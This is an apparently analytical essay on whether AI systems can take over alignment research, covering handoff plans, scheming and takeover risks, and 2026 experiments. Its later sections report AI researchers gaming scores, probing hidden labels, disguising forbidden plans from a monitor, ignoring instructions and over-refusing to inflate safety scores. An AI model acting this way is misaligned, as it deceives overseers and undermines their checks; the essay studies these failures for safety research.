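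AI systems can already write large numbers of routine tests, but they can't settle whether people should trust their judgement, because any doubt about it also applies to their answer. Greenblatt expects testing of AI judgement to depend on human taste and labour, and to be a huge mess if developers have only a few months for it, which is a good reason to start now. He also expects companies to solve many problems with short, checkable tasks for commercial reasons, so tests for long tasks with no clear answer most need early work.

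### Handing over unfinished agendas

A research agenda explains which questions matter, why they matter and what people have already tried. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (Vladimir_Nesov, 2025) argues that even a hopelessly incomplete agenda could be useful as a prompt for AI systems doing research. Without one, people would have to rely more on the systems' own judgement about what to work on. So it can make sense to work on agent foundations even if the research would take people decades and powerful AI is only a few years away.

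Nikola Jurkovic replied that AI systems will pursue an agenda only if laboratory leaders choose it, or if they let the AI systems decide and the systems choose it. AI systems might see the value of an unpopular agenda on their own, but Jurkovic thought researchers should make winning credibility for their work a major aim. Another commenter thought outsiders could use publicly available models instead, as they do today. Others doubted this, because laboratories might keep their best systems, or most of their computing power, for themselves.

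Charbel-Raphaël, another commenter, estimated that short timelines make this kind of research about ten times less useful, and worried that a mistaken agenda could lead AI researchers to entrench bad ideas. Ord's simple model gives about the same reduction for a question that AI has a 90 per cent chance of redoing. Some agendas would still be worth developing, particularly if hardly anyone has worked on them.

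The argument also affects how people should work on an agenda. An AI researcher can probably use a clear account of an open problem, including which attempts failed and why, long before the theory is finished. Such an account would also make errors in the agenda easier to find than a polished paper that presents only the successes. AI systems may soon be able to write hundreds of plausible agendas, but people would then face the problem of the 510 methods again, this time without even a held-out test to narrow down the agendas.

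### Training data and pipelines

Finished papers leave out most of the thinking behind them. Alignment researchers could record more of it by saving the edit histories of their documents, recording meetings, or describing their reasoning aloud as they work. Developers could then train AI systems to imitate the steps of research as well as its results. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda estimated that narrating his thoughts would make his normal work take 10 to 20 per cent longer. If ten researchers each did this for an hour a week, they would produce about 500 hours of recordings a year and lose roughly 75 hours of working time. They would also give up some privacy, and a leak could expose dangerous research.

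AI systems can generate their own practice material wherever a computer can check the answers, but they can't reconstruct why an expert abandoned an idea if nobody wrote down the reason. However, 500 hours of recordings is very little for training a model, so the recordings may be more valuable as examples for testing AI judgement than for AI to imitate.

AI systems could take over pipelines more easily than any other kind of preparation. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI evaluation organisation Apollo Research, distinguishes automating pipelines, where people design a process and AI systems carry it out, from automating research, where AI systems also come up with the ideas. A pipeline for monitoring might generate situations that tempt a model to misbehave, record what it does, check whether a monitor flags any misbehaviour, and train the monitor on the cases it missed. When a better model appears,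 developers can use it in the same pipeline and immediately get a better monitor.

Hobbhahn thought developers could automate many safety pipelines with existing models, but was much more sceptical about automating research with them. He expected AI systems as good as top researchers to make almost all of this preparation obsolete. He wanted to give developers a head start of a few months or years, so that as soon as each model arrived, they could use it to make the next one safer.

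Jurkovic draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same expectation. He suggests postponing projects that need a lot of engineering, since AI will make that work much easier. The two views are compatible if people build only the pipelines that developers need before AI could build them. That would include a monitor for the models in use this year, but probably not a large software platform for testing the systems of 2028, although someone still has to decide what that platform should measure.

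## What can be done where assistance fails

Even good preparation may not be enough in worlds where AI assistance fails. Premise 3 of the leverage argument is the stronger claim that work done now would help little in those worlds. That claim may be true of some failures and false of others, because people who discover that the AIs doing their research are unreliable have more options than people who go on trusting them.

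### Five ways for assistance to fail

| How assistance fails | Would people notice? | What they could still do | Work that helps now |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI systems scheme | Only if they catch one | Stop using the systems, train new ones, use the evidence to argue for a slowdown | Ways to detect scheming, and plans for what to do after detecting it |
| The research looks right but is wrong | Probably not in time | Very little until somebody finds the error | Independent checks and better evaluation |
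| The systems get good at building stronger AI before they get good at alignment | Yes, if somebody measures both | Slow capabilities research down | Better tests and training for alignment research |
| Companies don't assign the systems to alignment | Staff would, but outsiders might not | Persuade or regulate the companies | Reporting rules, and safety methods that are cheap to use |
| There is too little lead time | Yes | Slow competitors down, share methods, or hand off early | Agreements between countries, and methods that are quick to apply |

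Bowkis and colleagues point out that an alignment programme can fail in two ways even if no AI system is scheming. The researchers may find no way to align the next system, in which case the developer knows it has a problem. Or they may produce a convincing but wrong safety assessment, and the developer goes ahead.

A scheming system tries to avoid detection, so people may not notice the scheming. But an essay on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog hypothesizes that if an early system is misaligned enough to do irreversible harm, some known technique could probably reveal this in time. The hypothesis is hard to test before such a system exists.

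Researchers disagree about what a developer should do with a schemer it has caught. Training the system not to show the warning signs may only teach it to hide them. The developer could instead discard the system, train a new one by a different method, and use the detector only to accept or reject the result. Suppose that each method has an even chance of producing a schemer, and that the detector catches 80 per cent of schemers and never flags an honest system. A developer who discards every system that fails will end up with a schemer one time in six. A developer who trains each failing system until it passes could end up with a schemer half the time, if the training removes only the signs.

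Errors in the research itself may be even harder to notice. In most sciences, later work exposes earlier mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, a medium that 19th-century physicists thought carried light, until experiments and Einstein's special relativity led physicists to abandon it. Alignment researchers might discover their mistake only after a company has deployed a misaligned system, when it may be too late to correct it. AI systems may also make mistakes that a human reviewer wouldn't think to look for. For example, an AI agent might name a test file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested.

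Asking another AI system to look for errors is of limited help. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay observed that people can usually check whether a gap the system finds in an argument is real, but a report that nothing is missing gives them nothing to check.

Research findings that hold in a test can also fail to hold for the system a company eventually uses. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) covers ten measurable failures but does not examine whether the improvements it reports survive extensive further training on other tasks.

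A company could also have honest and capable AI researchers but use nearly all of them to build stronger AI. If it assigned 1 per cent of the 10,000 researcher-years in the earlier example to alignment, the field would get 100 researcher-years, the same as a hundred people working for a year. Fixing this failure doesn't require a scientific breakthrough. Staff could press for a larger share, and governments could require companies to report how they divide their AI labour.

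### Whether capabilities research is easier to automate

Another commenter on Carlsmith's essay argued that AI systems may be better suited to capabilities research than to alignment research. Developers can ultimately judge capabilities by objective measures such as revenue, or later the production of chips and electricity, but they have to judge alignment by human opinion, which may be wrong. They can also try again after failing to make AI more capable, but they may not get another chance after failing to align a powerful system. The commenter concluded that no amount of work on automating alignment can rule out that capabilities research is inherently easier to automate. The people least worried about this would push ahead fastest, so society would need laws or norms to restrain them.

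Carlsmith replied that this is very possible, and that restraint is extremely important even if people do manage to automate alignment research.

Ronny Fernandez explains how such a gap could arise. Looking successful is often easier than being successful, so training that can't distinguish the two will produce models that optimize for looking successful. This does little harm on tasks that people can easily check, but alignment has more tasks that are hard to check.

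Commercial pressure could narrow the gap. A third commenter described two experiments on how quickly brain cells reabsorb a chemical signal, which gave answers of about 1 and 10 milliseconds. Repeating the experiments wouldn't resolve the disagreement, because one of them rested on a false assumption about what it was measuring. Ordinary science needs researchers who notice such errors, so companies will want AI systems that can notice them too. Carlsmith agrees, but expects commercial pressure to help less with conceptual research.

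Even if capabilities research is easier to automate, alignment research could still go fast enough. Ryan Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen (2026) give a rough estimate in their alignment roadmap, a supplement to *AI 2040*, AI Futures Project's detailed scenario of how governments could handle advanced AI. In one version, if AI makes capabilities research x times as fast, it makes safety research x^0.6 times as fast, so when capabilities research is 15 times as fast, safety research is about 5 times as fast. If the two had been keeping pace before, the developer would have to slow capabilities research to about a third of its new speed to keep them together. That would be a large sacrifice for a company in a race, but AI progress would still be about five times as fast as it was without AI help.

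### A plan for a developer with a short lead

The roadmap concentrates on what its authors call Plan C. A responsible company leads its competitors by 1 to 12 months and will accept large costs to reduce the risk of an AI takeover, but governments do little to help. Greenblatt and Larsen, who describe the roadmap as a very rough draft, divide the company's work into four phases:

1. **Preparation.** This phase has already begun. It lasts until AI systems make labour in AI research more than three times as productive, or can do almost all of a senior research engineer's job.
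2. **Mitigation and elicitation.** The systems are now capable enough for scheming to be dangerous, and useful enough to speed up safety research a lot. The company keeps improving them while it limits the harm they could do and works on getting good safety research out of them.
3. **Pause.** The company stops raising general capabilities once its systems could take over safety research if they were aligned. It spends most of its remaining lead on making them trustworthy.
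4. **After the handoff.** The AI systems run the project. They have to align their successors while staying ahead of competitors or finding some way to stop them.

Greenblatt and Larsen say that a misaligned AI takeover is arguably the most likely outcome even under this plan, and they expect real companies to do much worse. They think companies will probably raise capabilities too quickly and never decide to hand off, and AI systems will end up in charge because people can no longer follow what is happening.

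A year earlier, Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, estimated the risk of takeover at 7 per cent under Plan A, which has the most political will behind it, and 75 per cent under Plan E, where almost nobody makes a dedicated effort. The difference in log-odds is about 3.7, or 37 times what one project adds in the earlier example. No single project could turn Plan E into Plan A, but the estimates suggest that a world where assistance is at risk of failing under one plan may be quite safe under another.

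Redwood Research argues that a company in a hurry should make the handoff when its systems are only slightly above the minimum capability for the job, rather than delay for as long as possible. More capable systems are more likely to scheme and are harder to oversee.

The case for an early handoff also depends on how much work there is to do. Suppose a company's competitor is three months from building a dangerous system, and preventing a disaster would take human researchers 25 years. The work has to go 100 times as fast as usual. If people check everything and that limits the speed-up to 10 times, the company will get through only two and a half years' worth. It could train a stronger system first, but if that takes a month, the work will have to go 150 times as fast as usual.

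A commenter in *Types of Handoff to AIs* accepts the uncomfortable implication that it could be right to give up control despite a serious chance that the systems are scheming, because the alternatives are worse. *Three Thoughts on Civilisational Handoff* suggests, more hopefully, that aligned AI systems might slow progress within a couple of weeks of a handoff, since they would be alarmed by its speed and probably better than people at negotiating with competitors.

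The argument for an early handoff is weaker if something else might still prevent the disaster, such as the competitor running into difficulties or a government intervening. A company that hands its project to schemers in the first month gives up the chance of either happening in the next five months. An early handoff therefore only addresses short lead time, and it makes things worse if the systems are scheming.

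Greenblatt and Larsen also consider what the company could do if handing off looks too dangerous. It could stop raising capabilities and let its competitors overtake it, which would free all its resources for safety and show governments that it was serious. But its leaders would probably refuse, and its competitors might ignore the resulting research. The company could also keep using AI systems under strict controls to gain a military advantage and buy time, or to help scientists enhance human intelligence.

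### A slowdown

*AI 2040* recommends, but does not predict, a more ambitious alternative called Plan A, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. As *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* explains, the two countries agree to ban runaway improvement of AI by AI and to verify each other's compliance. This would not halt AI, since the economy would still roughly double every year and only 8 per cent of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s.

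Both governments would need to know where the world's AI chips are. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports an estimate that they could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips, because most are in enormous data centres and sales records would reveal many of the others. Even if one secret project collected all the rest, it would have about a sixty-fifth as many chips as everyone else.

The politics look harder than the counting. According to Timewell's *AI 2040 Forecast Explained* (2026), a business column, the scenario puts the chance of Plan A at 3 to 15 per cent. It rates Plan D, in which a small safety team has little support from the rest of its company, the most likely, at 25 to 50 per cent.

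Work on Plan A can be worthwhile even if the plan is unlikely to happen. By Greenblatt's estimates, moving one percentage point of probability from Plan E to Plan A would reduce the risk of takeover by about 0.7 percentage points. The reduction would be smaller if the probability came from Plan D, where the risk is lower than under Plan E. Useful work now includes developing methods for verifying an agreement and drafting proposals that governments could adopt quickly after an alarming discovery.

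Slowdowns also help AI assistance succeed. One *AI 2040* author concedes that building AI systems competent enough at philosophy for a handoff may be very difficult, and that Plan A relies largely on having a huge amount of time with systems of roughly human ability. So a slowdown can turn a world where assistance would have failed into one where it works, and projects that do this were the most valuable kind in the earlier calculation.

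### Research that takes many years

Serial depth, one of Ord's reasons to start early, matters most where AI systems can't do the research. Nate Soares of MIRI illustrates it with a toy model in which alignment takes 1,000 researcher-years. People can do 900 of these in parallel, in five-year pieces. The other 100 are four serial lines of work that take 25 years each. If dangerous AI is 26 years away, bringing it two years closer would be fatal, even if all 900 years of parallel work got done as a result, because only 24 years would remain for the serial work.

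Soares was arguing against researchers who justify work that speeds up AI by saying it helps alignment even more. He thinks that studying existing systems can mostly be done in parallel, whereas developing the right concepts for thinking about minds is mostly serial. He notes that in mathematics and physics, a new generation has sometimes had to learn a flawed theory before anyone could find a better one.

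If he is right, people can't wait for assistance to fail before they start on theory. But starting now won't be enough if the work takes 25 years and superintelligence arrives in 2030. The argument for starting now is strongest when combined with a slowdown in AI development. If a slowdown delays superintelligence until 2040, people who start in late 2026 have about 13 years, and those who wait until 2030 have ten. Only the first group could finish work that takes 12 years.

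Early theory matters much less where assistance works. Redwood Research suggests that AI systems as capable as top human experts might run more than 30 times as fast as people. At 30 times human speed, they could do 25 years of serial thinking in ten months, and each year of it that people had already done would save them only about 12 days. Those 12 days could matter to a company with a one-month lead, but otherwise serial theory is mainly preparation for assistance failing. Soares considers theoretical work such as agent foundations badly neglected, but he is too pessimistic about it to want everyone to do it.

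### Human enhancement and brain emulation

If people can't trust AI systems to do the hardest research, they could try to make human researchers faster or more capable. Carlsmith lists brain emulation as one option, and Greenblatt and Larsen consider it the most viable in the time available. The roadmap's guess, made with very low confidence, is that emulation would take three to five years after fairly powerful AI arrives. It would also need a huge amount of AI labour and perhaps trillions of dollars. That makes it almost hopeless for a company with a lead of a few months.

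Emulation also needs AI assistance of a different kind. It could work even if AI systems were poor at judging arguments about alignment, as long as they were excellent at neuroscience. It would be much riskier if the systems were scheming, since they would be building their own replacements. Early work could at least establish whether the idea is promising enough to justify spending so much. Greenblatt and Larsen say they don't yet know how to decide this.

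### Giving safety methods to competitors

A company with good alignment methods but too little lead time could give the methods away, which would make safety cheaper for companies that can't afford to do the research themselves or don't want to. Redwood Research's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* lists this as one way a developer can reduce the danger from other developers' systems, along with limiting the spread of dangerous AI and strengthening the world's defences.

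One commenter on Soares's argument objected that nobody can apply a solution to every AI system at once, since each company and country still has to choose to use it. A method that adds 1 per cent to the cost of training would probably spread widely, but one that doubles the cost would appeal only to companies that were already worried, unless governments required it. So making a safety method less expensive can be as useful as improving it, particularly where companies don't take safety seriously. But sharing methods doesn't help if none of them works, and it spreads the damage if everyone adopts one that only appears to work.

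### Backup plans for misaligned AI

Even if a misaligned AI takes control, some outcomes would be better than others. Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024) proposes research on which kinds of misaligned AI people should prefer and how to make those kinds more likely. An AI that takes no pleasure in frustrating others would be less dangerous to bargain with. An AI that values additional resources less the more it already has would also be less dangerous to bargain with, because it would have less reason to risk a conflict to get everything. An AI with even a slight concern for people might leave them enough for a good life, since the whole solar system is a negligible fraction of the resources it could reach.

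Researchers could still shape some of an AI's traits where alignment fails, if some traits are easier to shape than others. It may be very hard to make an AI accept correction from people but fairly easy to avoid making it spiteful. Researchers could, for example, compare models trained only on games where one side's gain is the other's loss with models also trained to cooperate.

The traits have to persist after people have lost control, and nobody can safely test whether they will. As a last resort, a developer could train several models in different ways, test them all for the desired traits and use the best. Forethought calls this a "hail-mary" effort with a large chance of failing, partly because the models might recognise the tests and fake their answers.

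The value of such work depends on how good the partial rescue would be. In the earlier example, the chance of a bad outcome was 63.5 per cent. Suppose every bad outcome is an AI takeover, and a project raises by one percentage point the chance that the AI then treats people well. If being treated well after a takeover is a tenth as good as full success, the project is worth about 0.0006, far less than the 0.0105 from the project for the world where assistance works. If it is nearly as good as full success, as it might be for someone who cares mostly about the people alive at the time, the project is worth about 0.006. Hardly anyone works on this, so the first few researchers might raise the chance by more than one point.

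### Making failures noticeable

Most of these remedies require somebody to discover the problem in time. No company will give up its lead to fix research it believes is sound. The main exceptions are measures that people put in place beforehand, such as a slowdown already in effect or an AI trained not to be spiteful. Premise 3 is therefore close to the truth for failures that go unnoticed, but too strong for those that people discover.

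Greenblatt and Larsen make a similar distinction about their own plan. A company that knows its tests don't work can switch to methods it has some independent reason to trust, such as keeping the AI systems' reasoning readable to people, but a company that wrongly believes its tests work has no reason to change course.

Better evaluation helps by turning unnoticed failures into noticed ones. In the earlier example, assistance fails half the time, and the chance of a good outcome is then 0.03. Suppose people notice half of these failures and have a 6 per cent chance of recovering from each, with no chance of recovering from the others. If better evaluation lets them notice 60 per cent, the overall chance of a good outcome rises by

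0.5 × 0.1 × 0.06 = 0.003

which is not much, because people rarely recover even when they know about the problem. Doubling the chance of recovery to 12 per cent would add 0.015.

Evaluation is worth more if people can fix the failures they find. Suppose that in a third of noticed failures, the developer can replace the faulty systems and make assistance work, with the usual 0.7 chance of a good outcome. The average chance of recovery from a noticed failure is then about 0.27. Noticing an extra 10 per cent of failures adds about 0.014 to the overall chance of a good outcome, more than the 0.0105 from the project that assumes assistance works.

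False alarms can easily cancel this gain. If a test wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the AI researchers that would have succeeded, and developers abandoned them and were left with a 6 per cent chance, the loss would be 0.5 × 0.1 × (0.7 − 0.06) = 0.032. Developers therefore need enough lead time to investigate an alarm before deciding whether to give up on AI assistance.

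## Experiments on AI systems doing alignment research

In 2026 several groups of researchers gave AI systems alignment problems, or similar problems, and measured the results. The systems did very well when they had a score to improve, but poorly when they had to judge the quality of their own research. Because people had designed the scores, the experiments also give some idea of how much human preparation matters.

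### Research with a score to raise

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes an experiment in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on weak-to-strong supervision. In this task a weak model labels training examples, often wrongly, and a stronger model must learn from those labels. The weak model stands in for people, who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

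The score is the share of the gap between the two models that a training method recovers. Suppose the weak model gets 60 per cent of answers right, and the strong model would get 80 per cent right if trained on correct labels. A method that brings the strong model to 75 per cent recovers three quarters of the gap and scores 0.75.

Before the experiment, the team, which included Leike, chose two small open models and built three sets of problems, in which a model must decide which of two chat replies is better, whether a maths answer is correct, or whether a piece of code works. They removed patterns that would give away the answers, wrote working versions of known methods, and kept the correct labels on a server that returned only scores. They also gave the copies of Claude a forum for sharing findings and assigned each copy a different, deliberately vague direction, such as reweighting the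 training data.

Two of the authors had spent seven days tuning four known methods on the chat problems, and their best score was 0.23. The copies of Claude reached 0.97 in five days. Their work totaled 800 hours and cost about $18,000.

Chen Yueh-Han, Wen and Jan Hendrik Kirchner followed this in August with *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. The paper covers ten failures, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken opinion), and prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document). Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They repeatedly wrote a program to retrain a small open model for about half an hour, submitted the model for scoring, and used the result to choose what to try next.

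Each score combined three to five public benchmarks. For each benchmark, the researchers measured how far the method closed the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result. They then took the geometric mean, so a method scored zero unless it improved every benchmark. People picked the benchmarks and read roughly 25 questions and 25 model answers from each to check that it measured the right thing. They also kept one benchmark per failure hidden, and disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

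Scores rose for all ten failures, and every time the top method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark.

For seven of the failures, the researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety, who could spend up to eight hours on each idea. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, and on average the AI researchers needed 6.4 hours to get ahead. On three of the seven, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero.

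Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people had one attempt and never saw a result, while the AI researchers had about 150 scored attempts. The best of 150 noisy scores is also likely to be too high because of the optimizer's curse. The people in the April study could keep trying, but there were only two of them and they were tuning existing methods. Neither study shows what a good research team could do with the same feedback and a free choice of methods.

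The experiments are better evidence for premise 1, that AI systems will supply far more labour than people can. In August an AI researcher cost about $4 an hour, not counting the chips used to train the models, while the human researchers earned $150 an hour. At those prices a developer can afford to try a great many ideas, provided it has a way to tell which ones worked.

### Whether the gains held elsewhere

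The score of 0.97 probably overstates how good the method is, because the AI researchers could submit answers to the test as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues therefore applied two methods from the chat problems to maths and coding, changing only their settings. Anthropic reports that the better one scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, still double what the human-tuned methods had achieved. The other scored 0.75 on maths but made the model worse at coding.

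The team also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system, and got an improvement of half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic called it the most effective method, but according to Wen and colleagues it had scored 0.78 on the chat problems, so the trial doesn't show how the 0.97 method would have done. The team suspects that its way of reading off the model's preferences was too simple, and also thinks that AI systems doing research tend to exploit features of the models and data they work with.

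Other groups have since used the April task for different purposes. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), for example, covers how one AI researcher can sway another through the findings it posts. But its experiments use stored scores, so they don't check the original result.

The August methods carried over better, and still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The retrained models also did better on nearly all the failures that Petri tests for. Petri is an automated audit in which one AI model invents situations to provoke bad behaviour in another.

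However, the retrained models got worse at following instructions. Their scores on a standard test fell for all ten failures, and for five of them the drop was 9.5 to 12 points. The check on general abilities did not flag this because it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. A company might well refuse to release a model whose scores had dropped that much.

Higher scores also didn't always mean safer behaviour. For deception, the audit rated the untrained model 7.5 on a ten-point scale where lower is safer. A mid-ranked method lowered this to 5.4, while the winning method lowered it only to 5.7. The researchers audited just four methods for each of two failures, so the difference could be due to chance, but it may also mean that the final gains improved only the score.

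In the part of the study closest to a handoff, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, it found a set of 2,400 examples that brought the model's safety score to 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. This is impressive, but Sonnet 5 was trying to improve results on the same kind of audit that produced the score, and the early version had already had some alignment training. The two models were also almost equally capable, at 156 and 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether AI systems can align successors much stronger than themselves.

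### Gaming the score

Nobody on the April team foresaw how the AI systems doing the research would cheat. One system found that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually correct, so it ignored the weak model and had the strong one pick that answer. On the coding problems, some systems ran the code to check whether it worked, and some grouped the solutions by which AI model had written them and worked out which groups were usually right. Others found correct labels by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score went up.

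The team disqualified such entries and patched the loopholes, but the AI researchers found new ones. Some shortcuts also worked on test problems that the team had deliberately made different from the training problems, so those tests couldn't reveal the cheating. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours of work.

The August study had stricter defences against cheating. The AI researchers never saw any test questions, a monitor read their code before each run, and another monitor read the full records afterwards. The study found cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4 per cent. In two thirds of these, an AI researcher had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to get a higher score by chance. The rest mostly involved copying a benchmark's format or disguising a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the methods that the study reports as its best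 came from a confirmed case of cheating.

The true rate of cheating may be higher than the August monitor's results suggest. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models can find cheating in records of AI research. They collected 169 records that each contained cheating, most of it planted, and asked the models to identify the exact commands responsible. The median record had 264 commands, and the median number of cheating commands was one. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored about 65 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed commands and false accusations. The August monitor may have done better than this score suggests, because detecting that something is wrong with a run is easier than finding the exact command. If it detected half of the cheating, the true rate was about 5 per cent.

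In preliminary trials, Li and colleagues found that agents rarely cheated when their instructions explicitly forbade it. AI systems may also reduce cheating themselves. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes a process that repeatedly rewrites an AI research agent's software and keeps the versions with the best results. On a set of unfamiliar programming tasks, the first version cheated 55 per cent of the time and a later one 32 per cent, although the process never selected for honesty. A human-designed agent cheated 39 per cent of the time. There were only 38 tests, so the later version cheated on about three fewer than the human-designed agent, and it still cheated on nearly a third of them.

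### Research questions without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on research questions that no number could settle. They used the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One question, from a paper partly by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, was how language models' personas are structured and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model for analysing tables receives data unlike its training data. Only the question about personas is close to alignment.

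For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 got six days, $3,000 for its own usage, money for computer chips, web access, and several AI reviewers. The researchers who wrote the papers also wrote the questions, without hinting at promising approaches, and graded the results as if they were refereeing for the conference.

The agents did all the engineering, including fixing faults on rented machines and running hundreds of experiments, and wrote complete papers. But the researchers scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They found the writing almost impossible to follow, the choice of data poor and the conclusions too sweeping. For example, one agent tried a handful of signals inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could help.

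Both agents had begun with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' own first ideas, but abandoned them after small, unconvincing experiments. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Neither agent spent even half of its $3,000 budget.

The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the points that the human referees later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they needed to design better experiments or start again. They seemed unable to tell fatal objections from minor ones. If that is typical, giving AI researchers better critics will not be enough. It is also unclear how good the reviewer was, since one that rejected everything would have been right both times.

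Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating. The agents readily dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. However, they may have written up negative results partly because they had to submit a paper and had no option to say they had failed.

The team repeated the experiment on tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software, to check that Claude's setup had not caused the failures. GPT-5.6 Sol used up its budget in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, which left little for testing the best one properly. It found a suitable real-world dataset, which Claude had mostly done without, but otherwise failed in similar ways.

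The test covered only two questions, and the referees had their own preferred approaches and knew that an AI had written the papers. Some of the team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, which they disclose as a possible bias. Anthropic has a possible bias too, because it sells the model that succeeded in the other two studies. The result may not last long, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with stronger models.

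Claude Opus 4.8 did well in the August study and badly here, so a difference in model capability can't explain the different results. The presence of a score may not fully explain them either, because beating an untrained model on a benchmark is a much lower standard than writing a paper that a top conference would accept.

### What happened when the preparation changed

Several of the studies also tested premise 2, that preparation changes how useful AI labour is, by making small changes to the preparation. The first three changes in the table are from Wen and colleagues, the next three are from the August study, and the last is from Li and colleagues.

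| What changed | Result | Amount of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Each AI researcher got a different vague direction, instead of none | Score of 0.97 instead of just under 0.7 | One team of nine each way |
| Claude wrote a list of specific ideas in advance | Much lower scores | Informal trials |
| AI researchers had to follow fixed steps | Lower scores | Informal trials |
| AI researchers started from a human expert's idea | No clear difference | 30 runs each way |
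| AI researchers had a survey of earlier work | 29% of the gap closed instead of 21%, for sycophancy | One run each way |
| The score came from one benchmark instead of several | Gains did not reliably carry over to other benchmarks | Four single-benchmark teams |
| An agent building a benchmark got detailed instructions and sources, instead of one sentence | Harder benchmarks | One run each way for two benchmarks |

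The change from several benchmarks to one is the most relevant to the leverage argument. When a team of AI systems working on prompt injection could see its score on only one benchmark, its best method closed 71 per cent of the gap on that benchmark. On two other benchmarks for the same failure, the method closed 2 per cent of the gap on one and widened it by 12 per cent on the other. Three more teams each tried to raise the score on a single benchmark for jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to comply with harmful requests, and together they trained and scored 453 methods. On benchmarks that the teams hadn't seen, models trained with the three winning methods were on average about as safe as the untrained model.

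So a large amount of AI labour produced almost nothing of general use because the measure was too narrow. Leaving out a check can be just as harmful. On one of the jailbreak benchmarks, methods that made the model refuse too many harmless requests closed 80 per cent of the gap, while methods that avoided this closed 29 per cent. Without a limit on refusals, the researchers would have picked a model that was safe mainly because it refused too many requests.

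Li and colleagues at Meta studied whether AI systems can build good measures themselves. They asked an agent running on Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 to make benchmarks for AI researchers and keep revising them to be difficult but fair. When the agent was allowed to choose its own subject, it produced a benchmark on which Claude Opus 5 scored 98 out of 100, so the benchmark could hardly distinguish good models from excellent ones.

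The team then specified a subject: judging whether a reply resolves a reviewer's criticism. Opus 5 scored 83 on the benchmark the agent made from a one-sentence description, and 66 on the one it made from detailed instructions and a selected list of sources. For a benchmark about avoiding research ideas that have already failed, the scores were 91 and 84. Advice also helped partway through. When work on a third benchmark stalled, a person gave three suggestions to one copy of the project. Muse Spark's own score on the resulting benchmark was 64, compared with 88 on the benchmark from a copy that continued without advice.

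A benchmark can be harder simply because some of its questions are impossible to answer. AI judges checked for this, but they ran on the same model that had built the benchmarks. Each benchmark had only ten tasks. The detailed instructions always came with the selected sources, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Li and colleagues also expect the results to change as models improve.

These findings are fairly consistent. An expert's idea adds little when AI systems have a good score to raise, because they can discover by trial and error what the expert would have told them. But trial and error doesn't help until someone has defined success, and detailed human direction seems to make a real difference when the systems have to decide what to measure.

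Even where direction helps, the benefit may be brief. Vague directions raised scores a lot for Claude Opus 4.6 in April. In August, the researchers gave each of five copies of Opus 4.8 a different human idea for preventing jailbreaks. The copies explored more widely at first, but this advantage disappeared within about 20 methods, and their final scores were no better. The newer model may have needed less help, but the tasks and the rest of the setup also differed.

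Instructions may also fail because the agents don't follow them. In pilot runs, the agents settled on an approach too early, so Kirgis and colleagues told them to spend a minimum amount of time exploring. The agents acknowledged the rule and later ignored it.

### What success on well-specified tasks implies

The experiments support the leverage argument to the extent that people made the AI systems' success possible. People had to turn "make the model more honest" into several tests that a dishonest model would fail, keep the answers out of reach, and add checks for side effects. The same AI labour was far less useful with a single benchmark. When an alignment failure has no benchmark, AI systems have nothing to work towards, and Chen and colleagues list new and rare failures as a main obstacle to automating this work.

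Work on well-specified tasks could also help AI systems do research on vaguer ones. Wen and colleagues chose weak-to-strong supervision partly because a general method could help train AI systems to do research that people can't easily check. Preparing this one task would then be extremely valuable, but the method would have to carry over much more reliably than the ones they found.

But researchers had done much of the preparation in these studies for their own purposes, not for a handoff. They had already built the public benchmarks, and the August team only had to choose among them and check them. If that kind of work continues anyway, successful automation lowers the probability of worlds where assistance succeeds only if people prepare for it, and raises the probability of worlds where it succeeds whatever people do. In the example with four kinds of world, shifting ten percentage points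 from the first kind to the second halved the value of preparation. Human ideas also failed to improve the AI researchers' results, which suggests a shift the same way.

The August experiments are also limited because they were unusually quick. Training 150 methods for half an hour each takes about three days on one chip. Some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and if each trial took three days, 150 of them would take 450 days on one chip. More chips would shorten this, but the AI researchers would still wait longer for feedback. Preparation could then be more useful, because a cheap early test that predicted a long trial's result would save most of that time.

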